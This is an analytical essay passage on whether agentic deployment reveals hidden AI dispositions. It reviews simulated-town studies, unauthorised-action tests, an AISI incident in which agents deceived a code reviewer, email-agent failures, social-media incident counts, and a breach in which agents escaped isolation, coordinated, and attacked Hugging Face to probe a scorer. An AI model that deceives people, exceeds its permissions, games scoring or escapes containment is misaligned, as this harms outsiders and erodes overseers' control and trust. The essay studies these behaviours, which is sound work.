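Stakes can fall on the agent or on other people. In the simulated towns, agents that ran out of energy died, and this seems to have brought out lying in the Claude town, which had no crime. Claude agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the town's records showed they had unspent credits. This town had 18 confirmed cases, more than any other. All ten agents in the Gemini town also survived the full 15 days, so the Claude agents did not simply have more time to lie.

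The researchers found these cases by having a language model flag suspicious messages and then checking each flag against the records. Only 5 of the 16 flags in the Gemini town held up. The researchers excluded 11 other deceptions in the Claude town that were part of experiments the agents had announced. A test that counted only crimes would have ranked Claude as the safest model. So a disposition can stay hidden in an agentic setting as well as in chat if the tester measures the wrong kind of misconduct.

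Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents are more careful when their actions could harm other people. They wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action directly harmed someone's safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when its action would cause harm (17.9%, against 24.4%). All the harm was simulated, though, and the study did not measure whether the models treated it as real.

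In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in which agents could affect real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The agents did not break out of AISI's isolated test environment, unlike an agent in that month's breach of Hugging Face.

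The models seemed to differ in how often they took unsanctioned actions. These occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A calculation that ignores this dependence gives about a 2% probability that chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably overstates the evidence for a difference. The other five models may also have lacked the skill to do anything similar.

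The test itself caused part of the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions implied that the agent could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents also went too far in some runs with correct instructions, so the error does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. It is also unclear when, if ever, the agents reasoned about their targets as real rather than as part of the exercise.

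*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) quotes two researchers who disagree about what the agents' behaviour means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people built the agents to find ways into software, placed them in a permissive environment, and got what they asked for. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several companies have acted in ways their operators did not authorise, even though the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

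Mitchell's account explains why the agents attacked something, but it is less convincing about why they deceived an outsider to do it. Hobbhahn's account suggests a response that many models share, not a hidden difference between them. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that AISI had recently found cheating in every frontier model it tested for it. There was no matched chat test in July, but the incident counts against one explanation of misconduct, that models behave well whenever they are probably being tested, because these agents misbehaved during a test.

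### Less supervision

In chat, a person reads and replies to each answer, so a model never has to decide whether to go ahead without asking. In an agentic task it often has to, and models differ a lot in how often they ask. In the study of unauthorised actions, Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user before finishing in 45.6% of its runs, compared with 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Runs in which the agent asked first included an unauthorised action 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking was still associated with lower odds of overstepping after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the field of work. However, the simulated user turned down every proposal that went too far, so some of the benefit came from the user's refusals. Agents may also have asked mostly when a limit was easy to notice. Testing whether asking itself reduces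 overstepping would take an experiment that requires some agents to ask and prevents others from doing so.

Software can replace some human supervision by blocking forbidden actions. *Mind the GAP* compared runs with no monitoring, with silent monitoring and with forbidden tool calls blocked. Blocking reduced leaks of private information, but models attempted forbidden calls just as often. The models had no warning that the software would block them, so the experiment could test whether one blocked call discouraged others, but not whether a model behaves better when it expects someone to be watching.

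AISI had only general security monitoring in July, which detected unusual network traffic after the fact. It is now adding software that can monitor a test as it runs and block actions outside the test's scope. AISI did not compare monitored and unmonitored agents, so the incident shows only that weak monitoring allowed the behaviour to continue for longer, not that it encouraged the behaviour.

None of these studies varied how likely a model was to think someone was watching, so they can't distinguish deliberate concealment from mistakes that nobody is there to correct.

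### Authority over others

An agent that runs someone's email has power over its owner's affairs and over everyone who has written to them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six such agents, four on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own cloud computer, lasting memory, an email account and access to a group chat, and could change its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five attempts that failed.

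Several of the cases concern whose instructions an agent follows. The Claude agents did most of what strangers asked, such as listing and transferring files, as long as the requests did not look harmful. A Kimi agent gave someone who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another test, an agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but forwarded the whole email, which contained the number along with bank and medical details.

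One agent agreed to keep a stranger's secret and then, under pressure to delete the email that contained it, wiped its own mail setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. Before the wipe, the agent had asked the stranger to confirm twice but had not asked its owner.

Many of these failures look like mistakes about who is in charge and what an action will do, rather than a wish for power. They occurred in agents on both models, which suggests the models share a weakness. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example. They didn't try to estimate how often the failures happen, so the eleven cases can't rank the two models. The study had no chat baseline, although the social security number case comes close to one, since the same agent refused in words and then disclosed the number through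 an action.

The agents also used much less autonomy than they had. They could schedule their own work but rarely did, and they usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when their owner had told them to act independently. Faults in the scheduling software explain some of this, but the pattern persisted after the researchers fixed them. An agent with freedom may therefore rarely face the situations in which that freedom matters, and a short study can easily miss a tendency that appears only when the agent takes the initiative.

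In the simulated towns, agents had more formal authority: they could vote to change the rules, reallocate shared resources or remove someone. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and approved 98% of them, so they used their power often but rarely disagreed. GPT-5-mini's agents never voted. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all the towns, however, the records contain only two confirmed vote purchases and no completed bribes. The models differed in what they would propose, but the few completed deals suggest that the offers did much less damage than the messages alone would imply.

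Shared votes are still a weak test of power, because a proposal needed 70% approval and no agent could act alone. None of these studies put a single agent in charge of people or agents who had no way to overrule it. Of the six conditions, this one probably has the least direct evidence, even though it is closest to what people usually mean by power.

### Contact with other agents

Akkil and colleagues used the mixed town to compare how each model behaved among its own kind and among others. The table shows the share of actions that were crimes.

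| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI emphasises the Claude result and says that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The result is based on three crimes, two of them thefts, in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. If the ten Claude agents in their own town were equally active, they took about 41,000 actions and would have committed about 15 crimes at the mixed-town rate. They committed none, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But one agent committed all three crimes in the mixed town, and one theft may make another more likely, so the crimes are not three independent pieces of evidence.

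The drop in Grok's rate is much larger. Akkil and colleagues think the more law-abiding agents around the Grok agents may have restrained them. It is also possible that Grok agents provoke one another, and that three of them among seven others had fewer fights to join. Either way, mixing the models hid a tendency more than it released one. The standard deviation between the four models' crime rates fell from 2.8 points to 2.0. The same can happen in the straight-line model of genotypes when a new environment brings the lines together.

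Agents can also pass methods to one another without changing what any model tends to do. In the AISI tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Shapira and colleagues saw agents spread unsafe practices to one another, but in one of the failed attacks the agents also coordinated over a suspicious request. Whether contact makes an agent's behaviour better or worse seems to depend on which agents it meets.

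This makes it harder for developers to test a model before launch. Someone who tested Grok only alongside other companies' agents would have measured a crime rate of 0.4% and had no reason to expect 4.6% in a business that runs every agent on Grok. For Claude, the misleading test would be the one among copies of itself, which found no crimes.

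## Whether revealed behaviour would become common

Even if money, authority or contact with other agents brings out a hidden disposition, the resulting behaviour could still be rare. How common it becomes depends on how many agents work under such conditions and on how developers and users respond to it.

"Common" can also mean that there are many incidents in total, that the behaviour occurs in a large share of the tasks where it could occur, or that most models have the disposition. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

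### A million chats and a million agent tasks

Suppose a model moves funds without permission in 1% of the cases where it controls money. Few chats give it that control, say ten in a million where someone has connected a payment service. The expected number of unauthorised transfers is then 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and a developer who read all million chats would have about a one in ten chance of finding one. If the same model carries out a million agent tasks and a fifth of them give it control of money, the expected number is 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000.

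| | One million chats | One million agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the model controls money | 10 | 200,000 |
| Expected sightings | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Sightings per case involving money | 1% | 1% |
| Sightings per chat or task overall | 0.00001% | 0.2% |

The disposition is the same in both columns. Greater exposure alone multiplies the sightings by 20,000, much as longer lives multiply the cases of a late-onset disease. There are now many sightings, but 998 of every thousand tasks still pass without one. Even if every task involved money, a million tasks would produce 10,000 sightings, and the number could grow further only if people gave agents more tasks or the 1% rate itself rose.

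A 1% rate would soon be known. The first 10,000 tasks involving money would produce about a hundred cases, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. That assumes somebody records the cases and that the first users are typical. If the first users approve every payment by hand, they will stop most of the unauthorised ones, and the recorded rate will be lower than it would be once people stop checking.

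The total also doesn't show how many models are at fault. Twenty equally popular models that each misbehave in 1% of money tasks would produce 2,000 sightings, but so would one model that misbehaves in 20% of its money tasks while the other nineteen never do. If that one model became popular enough to handle half of all tasks, there would be 20,000 sightings, though the other nineteen models would still be behaving well. In general, most models would misbehave only if they shared the tendency. The models in Zhang's study seemed to share a tendency to overstep, but the models in the simulated towns did not share one towards crime.

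### Agents that share a model

Companies that use the same model may get the same mistake on the same day, whereas companies that hire different clerks can expect different mistakes at different times. Suppose a thousand agents pay invoices, and each has a 1% chance per day of paying one it shouldn't. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day and almost never more than 25. But suppose the 1% arises because one day in a hundred brings an unusual input, such as a new invoice format, that makes every copy of the model fail. Then no agents fail for 99 days, and all thousand fail on the hundredth. The average is the same, but a bank that could absorb ten bad payments a day might not survive a thousand at once.

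Agents do rely on only a few models. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agent products at the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Staufer and colleagues describe this reliance as a possible single point of failure, but also point out that it makes testing easier, because evaluators have only a handful of models to examine.

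Products built on the same model will fail in somewhat different ways, because the surrounding software also affects their behaviour. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often in Anthropic's agent program than in OpenAI's.

Buyers can rarely find out how often a particular product misbehaves. For 25 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The researchers worked from public documents and product demonstrations and did not test the agents, so some developers may have run tests and kept the results private. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

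### What people let agents do

How soon a disposition about money would show depends on how many agents control money now. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see the tool calls that its customers' agents make. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 of these calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and finance for no more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

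If those figures still held, a fifth would be far too high an estimate of the share of agent tasks that involve money. But the figures are probably out of date. They also cover only one company's models, and Claude did the classifying. Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real, so a cryptocurrency trade in the data may have been simulated. It also sampled individual calls, which gives more weight to tasks with many steps, and coding tasks tend to have many.

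Users also differ a good deal in ways the figures don't show. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching the agent and stepping in. That works for code, which can often be restored, but not for a payment that has already left the account.

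People also supervised difficult work less closely. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. Because the growth was smooth across Anthropic's model launches, the company concludes that people could already have given its models more freedom than they did. If so, exposure could rise quickly without a new model, just because users changed their settings.

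Surveys suggest that most people and firms are still reluctant to let agents act alone, especially with money. Chain Store Age describes a Visa survey in which six in ten consumers would not let an AI spend anything without their approval, while 27% were comfortable with it spending without limits. Fortune (2025) reports that only 6% of 603 business and technology leaders surveyed in July 2025 fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that firms in nearly every industry would let agents only look things up. Retail was the only industry where any firms would let agents carry out actions, and those firms, 5% of retailers, required human approval.

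Other surveys point to a fast change. PYMNTS (2026) reports that the share of chief product officers at large companies who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. Such a large drop in three months may partly reflect different respondents or a different understanding of the question. In finance, a Cloud Security Alliance survey described by TechInformed found that 62% of organisations had deployed agents and 85% of respondents expected agents to make payments for consumers. Vendors paid for this survey and for the one behind the 6% figure, and both measure what people expect or say they would allow. An agent's real authority can differ from either, for example if a busy employee approves every request without reading it.

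### Counting incidents on social media

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, tried to count cases of misconduct outside the laboratory. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search found 3.4 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 scored these from 0 to 9 for credible evidence that an AI had acted against its user's intentions or concealed something.

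After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 incidents scored 5 or more. About three-quarters scored exactly 5, and none scored 9. In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly more closely than the reviewers had agreed with each other.

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and the number of posts complaining about AI rose 1.3-fold. The increase therefore isn't just a matter of people talking more about AI. But neither comparison measures how much people used agents, which is the denominator needed for a rate. The number of incidents that such a study finds is roughly

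tasks carried out × incidents per task × share of incidents that someone posts and the filters recognise

A fivefold rise in the count of incidents is compatible with very different changes in how often agents misbehave. If people gave agents three times as many tasks and the share of incidents that reached the dataset rose by two-thirds, the count would rise fivefold with no change in how often agents misbehave per task. If use rose tenfold and reporting stayed the same, agents would be misbehaving half as often per task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot separate these possibilities. They list nine launches of more agentic models and software during the period, including new versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, so use probably grew a lot.

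Reporting may have changed too. An agent that deletes files leaves a record that a user can photograph, while a chatbot's misleading answer may be harder to recognise as misconduct, so a move from chat to agents could raise the share of posts with good evidence. But many incidents never reach X, because companies keep them confidential or users don't notice them. The researchers think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count.

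Posts on X are better evidence that a behaviour occurs at all in ordinary use, with no experimenter trying to provoke it. Someone asked an agent to create a demonstration account, and the agent gave the account a paid subscription by editing the live database. Another agent, after its owner withdrew its access to a group chat, took over a second agent's account and kept posting. In both cases, an agent used access it had for one purpose to do something else, which a model answering questions has little opportunity to do.

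Most of the harm was small or reversible. The largest financial loss occurred when an agent managing a cryptocurrency project's funds sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for far less. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suspect that poor judgement or misread instructions could explain many of the worst cases just as well as a hidden aim. They add that the same tendencies would do more damage if people trusted agents with more. This argument depends only on how much agents are entrusted with.

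The monthly count has not risen steadily since then. The project's Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's number, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). That is about the same as the 319 in the month to 12 March. If the observatory still counts in the same way, the monthly number must have fallen by almost half by June and then recovered. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) repeats the July figure, but it is a machine-written summary of press coverage, not a second measurement.

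### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents failing together happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing site. They obtained some private data there and gained control of a research computing cluster inside OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the incident did not affect OpenAI's products or customer data.

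Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 were at most a few percent of all the agents launched, but more than half of those that used the board. The second rate is higher because it is calculated only from agents that had met the revealing condition.

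METR traces the attack to impossible tasks. The test had told some agents to exploit flaws that could not actually be exploited, and many of those agents looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. They assumed that the scorer would check how they had found an answer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

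OpenAI's explanation is similar but also considers training. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also examined a training run that had contributed to the internal research model behind most of the attack. During that run, the model increasingly probed its surroundings for hidden files and weaknesses, and training rewarded some of this. OpenAI says the reward may have made the model more inclined to do the same in the tests.

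If so, agent training created or strengthened the disposition, which makes it closer to a new mutation than to a hidden variant. This is uncertain because the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, and METR did not check it. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR says outsiders would need to run the models themselves, search the training data for similar incidents and ideally repeat the training with parts of the data left out.

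The agents did not all behave alike, even though most of those responsible ran on the same model. Some left the board after noting that the attack was unethical, and one rejected another agent's proposal to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access. Others raised an objection and then dropped it. In its written reasoning, one agent at first rejected running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, but it went ahead after another agent posted an approval without the right to give one. Copies of a model share its dispositions, but each copy's behaviour also depends on which messages it reads first.

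OpenAI also re-ran the test with the software and standing instructions that its ChatGPT users get, and reports that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure "can" fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that customers were at much less risk than the incident implies, though "can" leaves room for smaller improvements. The company says its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. It estimates that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

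*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), compares three cases from that summer in which OpenAI or Anthropic models went beyond their limits and acted against real systems, one of them during the AI Security Institute's tests. IST asks whether the leading companies' models have crossed a shared threshold of ability. If they have, agents from several companies might do such things because they now can, and the lack of earlier incidents would be weak evidence that earlier agents had better dispositions.

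### What happens after a disposition shows

When a variant in a population of organisms begins to show its effects, it usually comes under selection. Selection makes a harmful variant rarer, as would happen to the famine variant in a permanent famine. A helpful variant may spread until every individual carries it, which biologists call fixation. The small-eyed beetles had more offspring than their siblings under constant light, so their variant could have reached fixation in a permanently lit grain store. A developer that finds a harmful disposition can act much faster than selection, by withdrawing or retraining the model.

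OpenAI's response to the July incident shows how quickly this can happen. It quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended for customers. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company isolated its test systems more strictly from the internet and from one another, and it now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that uses tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public launch of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it had been given.

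Shelving a model most closely resembles selection, since a model that never launches has no users and perhaps no successors built on its weights. Monitoring and isolation reduce how often a disposition leads to harm but leave the weights unchanged. The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's usual set-up is a reduction of this kind, so a company that ran the same model with other software might not see it. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible, or stopping safely, and to teach it to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. That could remove the disposition, but it could also hide it, as Khursheed's character training seems to have hidden cheating.

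All of this followed an incident that another company had noticed and announced. As early as late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the warning didn't reach the people who dealt with the security problem in July. Selection by developers therefore depends on who hears about a failure as well as on whether the failure is visible. People who could act on less dramatic misconduct, such as an agent quietly skipping an approval, may never hear about it. Developers also can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

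Users can push the other way, because an agent that skips an approval finishes sooner and its owner may see only the finished work. The agent that gave a demonstration account a paid subscription did complete its task. Suppose that models that cut corners in this way do 5% of agent work, and that customers like the quick results enough for the odds of choosing such a model to rise by 20% each month. These models would handle about 32% of the work after a year and about 81% after two. To stop the growth, developers would have to withdraw a sixth of these agents every month, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.

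Those numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether customers really prefer agents that cut corners. Experienced users in Anthropic's data approved fewer actions in advance, which fits the idea that people give agents more freedom after they succeed, but they also interrupted more often, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. A badly timed deletion or a missing payment can turn a customer against a product at once. Whether such behaviour becomes common probably depends on whom it harms. An owner harmed by an agent's shortcut has a reason to switch, but may never learn of a shortcut that harms a supplier, a stranger whose data the agent copied, or a company like Hugging Face.

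There is better evidence that training rewards misconduct that gets results. OpenAI found that its scoring had reinforced the model's probing for weaknesses, apparently before anyone understood what the model was doing. In breeding terms, OpenAI had accidentally selected for the trait. It has since expanded its use of programs that score how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, so such probing should now reduce the model's reward whenever those programs detect it.
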